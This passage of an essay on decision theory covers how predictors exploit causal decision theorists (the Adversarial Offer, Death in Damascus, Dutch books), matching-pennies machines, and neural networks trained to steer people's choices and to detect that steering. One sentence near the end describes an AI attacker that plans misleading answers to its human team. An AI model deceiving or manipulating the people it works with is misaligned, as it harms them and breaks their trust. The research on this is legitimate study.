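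A later study makes the strategic explanation still less likely. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, told some participants that they would train an AI to respond to proposals made in a later session, either by them or by other people. Participants who expected to make those proposals themselves could gain by accepting unfair offers now, because they would keep the money and the AI would learn to accept unfair offers from them. Across three experiments, people who were training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers concluded that these participants were relying more on intuition than on deliberation.

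Even an unplanned habit of refusing could deter an AI that learned to predict it. But people may refuse less often when the offer comes from a machine. The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* reports on a study at University College Dublin in which a partner offered participants 10 cents out of a dollar. Participants were significantly more likely to accept if they believed the partner was an AI. Treiman and colleagues found no such difference in their 2023 experiments, perhaps because they showed both kinds of partner only as anonymous silhouettes. If the Dublin result also holds for threats, more people would give in to an AI blackmailer than to a human one.

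## A seller who bets against the buyer's forecast choice

Someone who would refuse blackmail is better off if the blackmailer can predict the refusal. In other situations an accurate forecast is bad for people whatever they choose, so they want to do something the predictor did not expect. These situations are awkward for CDT because every act can look worse than some alternative once a person is confident of doing it. A seller who can forecast what CDT's followers will choose can use this to sell them boxes that are probably empty.

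### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took the best-known example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death relies on an appointment book written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book lists the city he is in.

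In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) follows the man's reasoning. If he thinks the book lists Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks better. If he then expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better again, so neither city is a stable choice. Newcomb's problem is different, because someone who becomes sure they will take both boxes still thinks taking both pays $1,000 more.

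Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add prices. Survival is worth $1,000, the trip to Aleppo costs $1, and Death's predictions are never wrong. If d is the person's probability that Death will be in Damascus, the causal values are:

- Staying: (1 − d) × $1,000
- Fleeing: d × $1,000 − $1

Someone who is 90% confident they will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. That makes them more inclined to flee, which lowers d.

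Many causal theorists think a rational person should keep deliberating until nothing changes. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) describes the procedure. The person works out the value of each act, becomes more confident of choosing the one that looks better, revises their beliefs about the world to match, and repeats. In this case, deliberation ends when d is 0.5005 and both acts have the same value. Joyce holds that people should not choose before this point, because they would be ignoring free information. Armendt thinks CDT gives correct advice at every stage, relative to the person's beliefs at the time. Both accept that someone who has reached the end may pick either city.

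So a follower of CDT pays a dollar for the trip about half the time, while followers of EDT and FDT stay in Damascus and keep the dollar. This is a minor problem for CDT but hardly a decisive one, because the person dies either way.

Another of Levinstein and Soares's cases, Death on Olympus, has more at stake. The trip to Aleppo is now free, and the person can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. The net payoffs are:

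| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative wherever Death is, so no standard version of CDT allows it, however long the person deliberates. But Death will be wherever the person goes, so climbing yields $500 and the other choices yield nothing. EDT and FDT recommend climbing. A convinced two-boxer can reject climbing, as they reject one-boxing, because it violates dominance. The case therefore does little to persuade anyone who already accepts dominance in Newcomb's problem.

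### Two boxes for a dollar each

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, devised a case in which dominance plays no part and the person can leave without losing anything. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes priced at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that they predicted the buyer would not take. Both sides believe that the prediction is right with a probability of 75%, and the buyer has no coin or other chance device. After subtracting the price, the buyer's results are:

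| | Seller forecast box 1 | Seller forecast box 2 | Seller forecast neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A follower of CDT reasons like this:

1. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities that the seller forecast box 1, box 2 and neither. They add up to 1.
2. Box 1 contains money unless the seller forecast box 1, so it is full with a probability of p₀ + p₂. Box 2 is full with a probability of p₀ + p₁.
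3. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more.
4. That box is worth at least ½ × $3 = $1.50 and costs $1, so buying it has an expected gain of at least $0.50.
5. Declining gains nothing, so it is better to buy.

Yet whichever box the buyer takes is empty three times out of four, so they lose an average of $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). The buyer can see this too. Once they have paid, they can infer from their own choice that the box is probably empty, and they will wish they had taken the other one.

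EDT takes this evidence into account before the purchase. It assigns buying either box an expected value of −$0.25, so it recommends declining. With a $3 prize, it would recommend buying only if the seller were right less than two thirds of the time.

FDT also recommends declining if the forecast comes from a model of the buyer's reasoning. If the buyer's decision procedure produced "box 1", the seller would probably have predicted this and left box 1 empty. But if the seller has only noticed that left-handed people tend to take the box on the left, FDT values the boxes as CDT does, because changing the output of the buyer's decision procedure would not change which hand they use. A follower of FDT who doesn't know the seller's method, but is sure that it involves no model of their reasoning, would buy a box and could lose as much as a follower of CDT, so FDT protects buyers from such sellers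 less completely than EDT does.

The usual defence of two-boxers is that they never had the chance to be rich. That defence is harder to use here, because when the seller forecasts that someone will buy one box, the other always contains $3, and the buyer could also have kept their dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that sellers would have a reason to make such offers, whereas nobody makes money from posing Newcomb's problem.

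### Any accuracy above one half is enough

The seller can profit from much less accurate forecasts by changing the prize. A follower of CDT will buy one of the boxes, so the seller only has to guess which one, and could be right half the time by tossing a coin. Let r be the seller's accuracy and M the prize in the box that the seller expects the buyer to leave.

The buyer thinks that at least one box is full with a probability of a half or more, so CDT recommends buying if M/2 is greater than $1. The seller actually pays out with a probability of 1 − r, and makes a profit if (1 − r)M is less than $1. Both conditions hold when

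2 < M < 1 / (1 − r)

There is always such a prize if r is above one half:

| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that work | Example | Least that CDT expects to gain | What the buyer loses on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 60% | $2.00 to $2.50 | $2.20 | $0.10 | $0.12 |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.70 |

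The seller earns the most by setting the prize just above $2. The average profit per sale is then almost 2r − 1 dollars, where r is the seller's accuracy, which comes to about 2 cents at 51% accuracy and 50 cents at 75%. A follower of CDT is therefore safe from such offers only if the seller predicts no better than chance.

### Paying $0.20 to avoid the offer

A causal theorist might object to counting expected losses, because the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the offer into a Dutch book, a series of deals that a person accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The seller makes the forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday the seller lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. The buyer knows all of this in advance.

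On Monday, a buyer who follows CDT forecasts Tuesday's purchase like any other future event. They know that they will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so they expect to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 is cheaper, so CDT recommends it. The buyer then loses $0.20 for certain, though they could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. A follower of EDT who knew that they would switch to CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the fault lies in CDT's recommendation on Tuesday.

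CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem, but there it changes because of the forecast. A precommitment can affect what is in the box only if it is made before the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Here CDT's advice changes only because Tuesday's choice is no longer in the future.

The sure loss arises only if the buyer cannot make a binding commitment on Monday. A buyer who could commit then would still lose money on average. The forecast already exists on Monday, so CDT would have the buyer commit to whichever box looks better, and that box will be empty three times out of four. A commitment made before Sunday could influence the forecast, and CDT would then rank committing to buy nothing above committing to buy a particular box.

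*Death in Damascus*, a LessWrong article, describes an earlier scheme of this kind. While choosing a city, the person can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if they survive. If they follow CDT without revising their beliefs, they buy it. Once they have chosen, they realise that Death will be there and the ticket is worthless, so the seller can buy it back for a cent. *Death in Damascus* adds that letting the person reconsider until they reach a stable choice does not solve the problem, because neither city is a stable choice.

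### What a coin is worth

Now suppose the buyer has a fair coin whose result the seller can't predict. If the seller has filled only one box, choosing a box by coin toss gives the buyer an even chance of finding $3, for an expected gain of ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If the seller expected the buyer to take neither box, both are full and the gain is $2. Tossing the coin therefore turns an average loss of $0.25 into an average gain of at least $0.50, and EDT and FDT both recommend it.

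CDT never strictly prefers the coin. By causal reckoning, the coin is worth the average of the two boxes, and an average can't be higher than the larger of the two numbers. If the buyer thinks box 1 is full with a probability of 60% and box 2 with a probability of 40%, the values are:

- Box 1: 0.6 × $3 − $1 = $0.80
- Box 2: 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20
- The coin: ½ × $0.80 + ½ × $0.20 = $0.50

At even odds all three options are worth $0.50, so CDT permits the toss but doesn't require it. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically, and so picks box 1, is also following CDT, and a seller who knows this habit will leave box 1 empty.

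Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, shows that this is a general feature of standard expected utility theory. When choices don't affect the state of the world, a person has no reason to mix a better option with a worse one. He argues that flipping a coin helps in Death in Damascus because it makes the person unpredictable to Death, not because the person is unsure what they will do. Going to Aleppo for certain would be just as good if Death couldn't foresee it.

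Ahmed turned this into an objection to CDT by charging for the coin. In Levinstein and Soares's version, going to either city is free and the coin costs $1. The coin gives the person an even chance of living, while choosing a city without it means certain death. But at least one city always has a causal value of $500 or more, and buying the coin has a value of only $499, so CDT recommends not buying it.

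In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed reports Joyce's reply that someone with no idea where Death is will already think that going straight to either city gives them an even chance of survival, so paying for the coin would mean paying for something they believe they have. Joyce describes their beliefs about each city correctly, but his answer requires them to set aside, when it matters most, their belief that Death will be wherever they choose to go.

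### Sellers who penalize a toss

Choosing by coin toss helps the buyer only if the seller doesn't respond to it. Like Nozick's predictor, a seller can penalize people who randomize. How this affects buyers who follow CDT depends on whether the seller predicts that they will toss a coin or sees them do it.

If the seller forecasts a coin toss and leaves both boxes empty, a buyer who tosses loses $1. But the seller may also lose the sale under this rule, because a follower of CDT who thinks the seller probably expected a toss will conclude that both boxes are probably empty and buy neither. No choice is stable. A buyer who is confident of buying one box will think the other is better, one who is confident of declining will think both are full, and one who is confident of tossing the coin will think both are empty.

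A seller can do better by watching the buyer. The seller fills the boxes as usual, according to which box they expect the buyer to take, but removes the money if they see the buyer toss a coin. Tossing a coin then causes the buyer to lose $1, so CDT rules it out. The buyer faces the original Adversarial Offer again and buys a box that is probably empty.

The seller doesn't even need to be observant. If they notice a toss with a probability of s, and otherwise one of the boxes is full, the coin is worth

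(1 − s) × $0.50 − s × $1 = $0.50 − $1.50s

This is positive as long as s, the chance that the seller detects the toss, is below one third, so followers of EDT and FDT should then toss the coin. Even without a penalty, a follower of CDT values tossing the coin no more than taking the better box, so any risk of a penalty makes them prefer the box. A 1% chance of detection is enough to stop them from tossing the coin, and they lose $0.25 on average instead of gaining $0.485.

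Armendt notes that forbidding or punishing randomization in a problem restricts people's options from outside, but he also warns against claiming to solve a problem by adding options to it. A causal theorist might doubt that a seller could notice a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that noticing one is no less realistic than predicting a choice. That seems right if the buyer is standing in front of the seller, though someone buying online could toss a coin in private. In either case, the penalty doesn't force anyone to lose money, because the buyer can still decline both boxes.

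### Turning down a free $1,000

*Frustration and Delay* presents a case against CDT in which nobody has to pay. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $1,000,000. A person can take A now, take B now, or take a free $1,000 now and choose between the boxes in five minutes. Five minutes ago, experimenters scanned the person's brain to predict which box they would end up with, and put the million in the other one. The prediction is correct with probability c. Taking the $1,000 doesn't affect which box the person will choose or where the million is, and it isn't evidence about either.

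It seems obvious that they should take the $1,000. According to CDT, however, the values are:

- Box A now: $1,000,000 × the probability that the million is in A
- Box B now: $1,000,000 × the probability that the million is in B
- The $1,000 first: $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000

The first two add up to $1,000,000, so one of them is at least $500,000. If c is 99%, the third is only $11,000. CDT can recommend the free money only if c is at most 50.1%.

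Ahmed argues that taking the $1,000 and then B is not one of the person's options. The calculation looks mistaken because this combination should be worth $1,000 more than taking B now, since a person who thinks the million is probably in B will still think so after taking the $1,000. The person can put off the choice, but they can't choose now what they will do later. Under CDT, they therefore have to forecast their later choice, and the forecast is that they will almost certainly pick the empty box.

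Joyce's reply about the coin doesn't work here. By his reasoning, choosing a box in five minutes offers the same chance of a million as choosing one now, so the person gives up the $1,000 for a gamble they could have had anyway. Deliberating for longer doesn't help either, because under CDT deliberation never settles at a point where the person might take the money. Ahmed remarks that causal theorists usually accuse one-boxers of turning down a free $1,000.

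This case is stronger than the Dutch book in one respect, because the person doesn't need to know in advance that they will follow CDT later. It also doesn't depend on any principle about how choices on different days should fit together. The person makes one choice and gives up $1,000 they could have had for free.

### Staying undecided

Schwarz agrees that buying a box would be a mistake, but denies that CDT recommends it. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he argues that an act must have the highest expected value at the time of choice, when the buyer's beliefs reflect what they are about to do. By that standard, choosing box 1, choosing box 2 and choosing neither are all wrong. The buyer should stay undecided between the boxes until something other than deliberation settles the choice.

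If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, it works like a free coin. The buyer gains $0.50 on average and does better than a follower of EDT who declines. In *Dicing with death*, an earlier post, Schwarz applies the same idea to Ahmed's coin. He scores survival as 10 and death as 0, and lets f be the cost of the coin. The average scores are:

| What Death can predict | Staying undecided | Following EDT |
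|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the indecision ends | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the indecision ends | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows favour CDT only if its followers alone are allowed to stay undecided. If people can choose to stay undecided, a follower of EDT would also do so in those cases, because it is as good as a free coin that Death can't predict.

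Ahmed's objection concerns the third row. The Adversarial Offer also belongs there, because its seller predicts the chosen box correctly three times out of four. Schwarz accepts that indecision is no longer stable in such cases, because an undecided person knows that it will probably end badly. He suggests that CDT may then give no advice, or may need an additional rule for choosing among unstable options. Under one such rule, the person compares how good each option looks once they are confident of taking it. This rule favours buying Ahmed's coin, and would also favour declining both boxes and taking the free $1,000.

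Those answers are sensible, but the rule produces them by valuing each option as EDT does. A causal theorist who accepts the rule would follow CDT when a stable choice exists, as two-boxing is in Newcomb's problem, and EDT otherwise. The seller could not exploit this theorist, but the theorist would still have to explain why the evidence a choice provides should count only when no choice is stable.

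### Whether a true follower of CDT can be predicted

A bolder reply is that the seller's forecasts are impossible. Schwarz quotes William Harper's remark that a person who deliberates to the point of indifference "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". If following CDT properly makes a buyer's choice of box random, nobody can forecast it, and a buyer who is forbidden to randomize cannot follow the theory.

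Oesterheld and Conitzer answer with the example of a buyer that is a deterministic computer program. A seller who has its source code can run it and see which box it takes. If CDT requires unpredictability, such a program cannot follow CDT, however carefully it calculates causal values. They find that conclusion unsatisfactory, partly because they want a theory that artificial agents can follow. People are also predictable, though less so, and most follow exploitable patterns even in rock-paper-scissors. The seller needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, so the appeal to unpredictability works only for people whose choices have no pattern.

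Randomizing may not protect a program from a seller who simulates it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a version in which the seller runs a copy of the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the copy doesn't take. If the copy takes neither, the seller puts the money in a random box. As with Neal's several simulations, the buyer benefits from randomizing if the copy makes a separate random draw. But if the buyer and the copy can't randomize independently, the best policy, according to the paper, is to take neither box. If both make the same draw, for example, the buyer always pays $1 for an empty box.

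### More cautious versions of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a CDT buyer might also resist the seller by considering a range of probabilities and judging each option by its worst expected value within that range. Suppose each box might be full with any probability from 25% to 75%. The worst expected value of buying either box is −$0.25, so the buyer declines both. This version of CDT still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better whatever the probabilities are.

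Zollman shows that people who use a worst-case rule like this one can strictly prefer randomizing, because a coin protects them against being wrong about either option. Here, choosing a box by coin toss is worth at least $0.50 across the whole range, so the buyer wants to toss the coin. But once it lands on box 1, that box again has a worst value of −$0.25, and the buyer no longer wants to pay for it. To carry out the plan, they would have to ask a friend to toss the coin, buy the box and not tell them which one it was until afterwards.

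Solomon proposes risk aversion instead. He discusses Spencer and Wells's frustrating predictor, where a person can take $40 in an envelope or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which cautious people give less weight to their chances of a better result, for example by squaring the probability. Suppose someone squares it and thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor forecast the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. They value each box at $31.25, which is less than the $40 in the envelope, so they can take the envelope without abandoning causal reasoning. Solomon accepts that risk aversion can't explain every case of this kind, including Ahmed's coin.

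The same caution would help in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who squares the probabilities and thinks each box is equally likely to be full values either one at ¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and declines. But the seller can raise the prize. This buyer will always accept if the prize is above $4, and a seller who is right more than 75% of the time can offer such a prize and still profit. At 80% accuracy, a seller who offers $4.50 makes the sale and earns ten cents on average.

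## Machines that learn a player's habits

Someone who suspects that a seller can predict which box they will buy can refuse both boxes, but a player in matching pennies cannot abstain. Two players secretly turn a penny each to heads or tails, then reveal them at the same time. One player wins $1 from the other if the pennies match and pays $1 if they differ. A machine that plays for a match wins exactly when it has predicted the person's choice, so its score measures how predictable the person is.

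### What a fair coin guarantees

Suppose the person tosses their penny, and the machine can't foresee how it will land. If the machine shows heads with a probability of g, the pennies match with a probability of

½g + ½(1 − g) = ½

The g drops out, so the person breaks even on average whatever the machine does. Someone whose choices the machine predicts at a rate of q loses $1 with a probability of q and wins $1 otherwise. Their average loss per round, in dollars, is

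q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

At 60% accuracy that is 20 cents a round, and at 70% it is 40 cents.

If the machine is right 60% of the time whichever side the person picks, EDT values heads and tails at −$0.20 each and the toss at zero, so it recommends tossing. FDT does too, as long as the prediction depends on how the person chooses. CDT never strictly prefers the toss, for the same reason as with the seller's two boxes. A follower of CDT who tries to outguess the machine every round may create a pattern that the machine can learn.

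### Two machines built from relays

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built SEER (Sequence Extrapolating Robot), a machine to play matching pennies against his colleagues. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) presents its rules and a software reconstruction.

SEER described each situation by three facts: whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it had won the last round. That makes eight possible situations. For each one it kept a counter, which went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when switching would have won. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so old rounds soon ceased to matter. SEER also stored the results of its last two rounds in each situation, and used them like this:

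- If it had won both, it did what the counter indicated.
- If it had won one, it did so with odds of three to one.
- If it had lost both, it chose at random.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked at the same laboratories and built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations, but from the player's side. For each situation, it stored what the player had done the last two times. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it played at random. For example, if a player had twice lost, switched and lost again, and had then switched both times, the machine would predict another switch the next time this happened.

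Stanton, in *The Aaronson Oracle*, quotes Shannon's 1953 memorandum on how to beat the machine. A player who kept track of everything in the machine's memory could win three rounds out of four, earning an average of 50 cents a round at a dollar a round. Shannon thought this extremely difficult to do in one's head. A player who tosses a coin prevents the machine from exploiting their habits but can't exploit its mistakes, so they can't expect to make such a profit.

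### How often the machines win

Hagelbarger reported that the two machines played several thousand games against each other, and that Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. The software versions gave almost the same result, with Shannon's winning an average of 55.8 rounds per game over ten games of 100 rounds. After 50 rounds it led by 26.9 to 23.1, because neither machine had stored much data yet. Breazu and colleagues also wrote a program that searches the whole game for the longest earlier sequence matching the latest rounds. It beat both machines, winning 54.6 rounds in 100 against SEER and 57.3 against Shannon's.

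There is less evidence about games against people. Shannon's machine, now in storage at the MIT Museum, has a final score of 5,010 wins to its players' 3,507. At $1 a round, that 59% win rate would have cost the players about 18 cents a round. The score comes from an exhibit, where nobody controlled who played or how hard they tried.

Scott Aaronson later wrote a program that predicts whether someone will press "f" or "d" next. Aaronson, whom Stanton quotes, said it was right between 70% and 80% of the time and that he couldn't beat it himself despite knowing how it worked. For one student, its predictions were right exactly half the time. At 70% to 80% accuracy, a player would lose 40 to 60 cents a round, two to three times the 20 cents lost at the 60% accuracy estimated earlier for digital twins. Aaronson's program had an easier task in one respect, because it could use the same person's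 earlier choices between the same two keys.

Satat, in *Mind Reader*, describes a program of this kind in full. It combines 26 simple predictors:

- Eight look for a preference for one key, or for repeating or switching, over the last 5 to 20 presses.
- Ten look for repeating patterns, such as right, left, left, right, left, left.
- Four follow Shannon's approach and four follow Hagelbarger's, with memories of different lengths.

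After each press the program updates the weight of every predictor:

weight of predictor j ∝ exp(−η × total error of j so far)

The constant η controls how fast a predictor loses influence. In a game to 50 points it is about 0.18, and a confident wrong guess leaves a predictor with about 30% less weight than a confident right one would. The program then draws its own guess at random, with odds that depend on the weighted predictions. When Satat had a computer press keys at random, the program was right 50% of the time and none of the 26 predictors stood out. The game lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds, so it was almost a tie.

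### Why people are not random

More than a century of research has found that people are bad at imitating coin flips. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) summarises this research as showing that people switch between outcomes too often, avoid long runs, and keep the totals too even, and that these habits persist across different instructions and levels of education. A machine can exploit the first habit by always predicting a switch. Against someone who switches 60% of the time, it will win 20 cents a round on average.

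Part of the trouble is that people misjudge what randomness looks like. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), AI agents proposed and tested theories of how people judge which of two sequences is more random. The best model compared each sequence's rate of switching with an ideal rate that differed from person to person, and also factored in uneven totals and long streaks. Someone who tries to look random by their own standard may therefore follow a personal pattern.

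Psychologists disagree about why people are bad at producing random sequences. An older view is that people produce randomness by suppressing their habits, and fail when they can't suppress them. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) argue instead that the mind draws each item from close to the previous one and tends to keep moving in the same direction. Their participants made the same errors with sets of items they had only just learned, which is hard to explain on the older view because they had had little time to form habits.

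Limited memory seems to be only part of the reason people struggle to produce random sequences. In *The role of the working memory storage component in a random-like series*, letting people see their past choices did not make their sequences more random overall, though it delayed the decline in randomness as they tired. *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?* reports that after experience with random sequences, participants' rate of switching fell to the correct 50%, which should not happen if a short memory forces people to switch too often. Such experience can evidently remove one flaw, but a program with 26 predictors can look for others.

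People can also come close to random play when an opponent punishes their patterns, according to earlier research described in *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load*. But they still tend to switch after losing, and do so more when they are thinking about something else. Shannon designed his machine to detect reactions like this. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), nine people played rock-paper-scissors, and a few of their sequences against each other were more irregular than any they produced against a random number generator. Most were not, and nine people are too few to show that a human opponent reliably helps people play more randomly. A coin or a random number generator is a safer choice for someone who wants to be unpredictable.

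### When it pays to be predictable

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor rewards people it expects to one-box, so a player who hides their choice can earn less. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, Box A always holds $1 and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. With these boxes, a predictor that can detect only which choice is more likely would fill Box B if that choice is one-boxing, leave it empty if it is two-boxing, and toss its own coin if the two are equally likely.

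A person who always one-boxes gets $3. Someone who decides by flipping a fair coin finds Box B full half the time, which is worth $1.50 on average, and takes the dollar in Box A half the time, which adds an average of $0.50. Their average total is $2, a dollar less than they would get by always one-boxing.

A loaded coin does better, as it did with the original prizes. Let p be the probability of one-boxing. As long as p is above one half, Box B is always full and the person averages

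3 + (1 − p) = 4 − p dollars

A coin that gives a 51% chance of one-boxing has an expected payoff of $3.49. EDT and FDT would both recommend this coin over certain one-boxing if the predictor gets the odds from a model of how the person decides. CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

The extra 49 cents depends on the predictor's knowing the odds exactly but being unable to respond to anything except which choice is likelier. Other predictors would make randomizing less attractive:

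| | Predictor sees which choice is likelier | Predictor fills Box B with probability p | Predictor leaves Box B empty if the person randomizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| One-box 51% of the time | $3.49 | $2.02 | $0.49 |
| Toss a fair coin | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Always two-box | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

A machine that learns from behaviour won't know the odds exactly either. If it counts a person's last 101 choices, someone who one-boxes 51% of the time will by chance show a two-boxing majority about 42% of the time, so they would average only about $2.23. Someone who one-boxes 75% of the time would almost always show a one-boxing majority and would average $3.25. So a person who wants to profit from randomizing here also has to be fairly predictable.

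### A network trained to steer people

A machine that can predict choices can also learn to influence them. In the earlier landmark study, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained one neural network to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to choose what the player would see or earn next. They trained it against the first network because training it on real people would have taken far too many rounds. They then tested the adversary on new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

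In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, but it could time them to steer people toward one target square. The researchers trained the first network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target square until the player had settled on it, then used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it. This resembles the seller who puts money in the box that the buyer will leave. The method depended on knowing the habits of the kind of player it faced. An adversary trained on human data got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target square only 55% of the time.

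The second task had 350 trials. People had to press a key when they saw a common "go" signal, which appeared in 90% of trials, and hold back when they saw a rare "no-go" signal. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, and it received no information about how the person was doing. After it had trained on 770 people, 139 new participants made an average of 11.7 errors against it, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of about a quarter. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors.

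The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. The first network learned from 232 people whose partner repaid at random. The researchers then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. It played 209 people and earned significantly more than the random partner had. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply. The same method can also be used for a purpose that many people would welcome. The researchers trained another adversary to make the two sides' earnings equal, and with 155 people it left a smaller gap than either of the other partners.

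In a statement from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The participants had only cents at stake and little reason to search for better rewards. People might explore more if the choice mattered to them, but many choices people make on their phones matter no more than these did.

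### Steering with a simple pattern

Later work showed that a few handwritten rules can steer people about as well as a neural network. The Choice Engineering Competition used the same task of 100 choices, with 25 rewards for each option, and paired 3,521 people with algorithms from different teams. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning algorithm, which was based on the idea that people like regularity. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target option, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they came back. The algorithm placed most of the other option's rewards where a player who stuck with the target would miss them, or left them until the end.

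The 262 people who faced this algorithm chose the target option 69.8% of the time. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. Some people in the first group may have divided their choices evenly because they happened to find the late rewards, so the difference doesn't measure exactly how many rewards people lost because of the steering.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), who organised the competition, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that mathematical models of choice were the most successful way to bias people. The two results may be compatible, because the competition had separate tracks for schedules fixed in advance and for algorithms that responded to the player. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' winning algorithm was in the second track and beat the best fixed schedule by about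 five percentage points.

### Why a coin is not enough

The machine could not have steered a player who chose by coin toss in these two-option games. Such a player would choose the target half the time and find each of the 50 rewards with a probability of one half, however the machine timed them, for an average of 25. The people who faced the pattern algorithm also averaged about 25, so tossing a coin would not have improved their results. The players who found 28 did better than a coin toss would on average, presumably by responding to what they saw.

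The guarantee of 25 exists only because the rules fixed the number of rewards. A machine that can reduce the rewards on both sides can lower a random player's earnings to any level. In the trust game, someone who invests a random amount between 0 and 20 units puts in 10 on average. The machine doesn't have to predict the amount, because it receives that information before choosing what to return. If it returns nothing, the person keeps an average of 10 units a round, compared with 20 if they had invested nothing.

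Randomizing would be even worse in the go/no-go task, where the right response is always obvious. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to press the key would make about 175 errors, compared with 11.7 for people who faced the adversary and did their best.

A machine can also change the information a person receives. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI attacker that belongs to a human team and plans its answers using a model of how its influence on the team will change. A team that decided at random whether to follow its advice would still accept some of the bad answers. The three theories disagree less about all these cases than about Newcomb's problem, because a person's choice affects what the machine does later, and CDT takes such effects into account.

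### Detecting the steering

People who can't protect themselves by being unpredictable might still be able to detect that a machine is steering them. *Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a test that uses records of a person's choices. The researchers fit a neural network with only four internal units to each person's behaviour. They then calculate where the person's leaning towards an option would settle if that option kept giving no reward.

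In a two-option task, this resting point was −0.24 without steering and +1.11 with it. If these figures are log-odds, the probability rises from about 44% to 75%, so steered players kept favouring an option even after it stopped giving rewards. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes a person's general tendencies rather than only nudging them from one choice to the next. They found a similar reversal in a go/no-go task (p = 0.013).

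A person's resting point before any steering also predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The people who resisted, about 36%, had started out almost indifferent between the options. A company could therefore use the same measurement to protect its most susceptible users or to target them.

George and colleagues suggest that auditors flag users whose resting point moves outside the range found in people nobody is steering. Auditors would need records from such people as well as the user's own, which the company being audited usually holds. They would also need to investigate each flag, since a person's habits can change because one option has become better.

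## Prices set from forecasts of what a customer will pay

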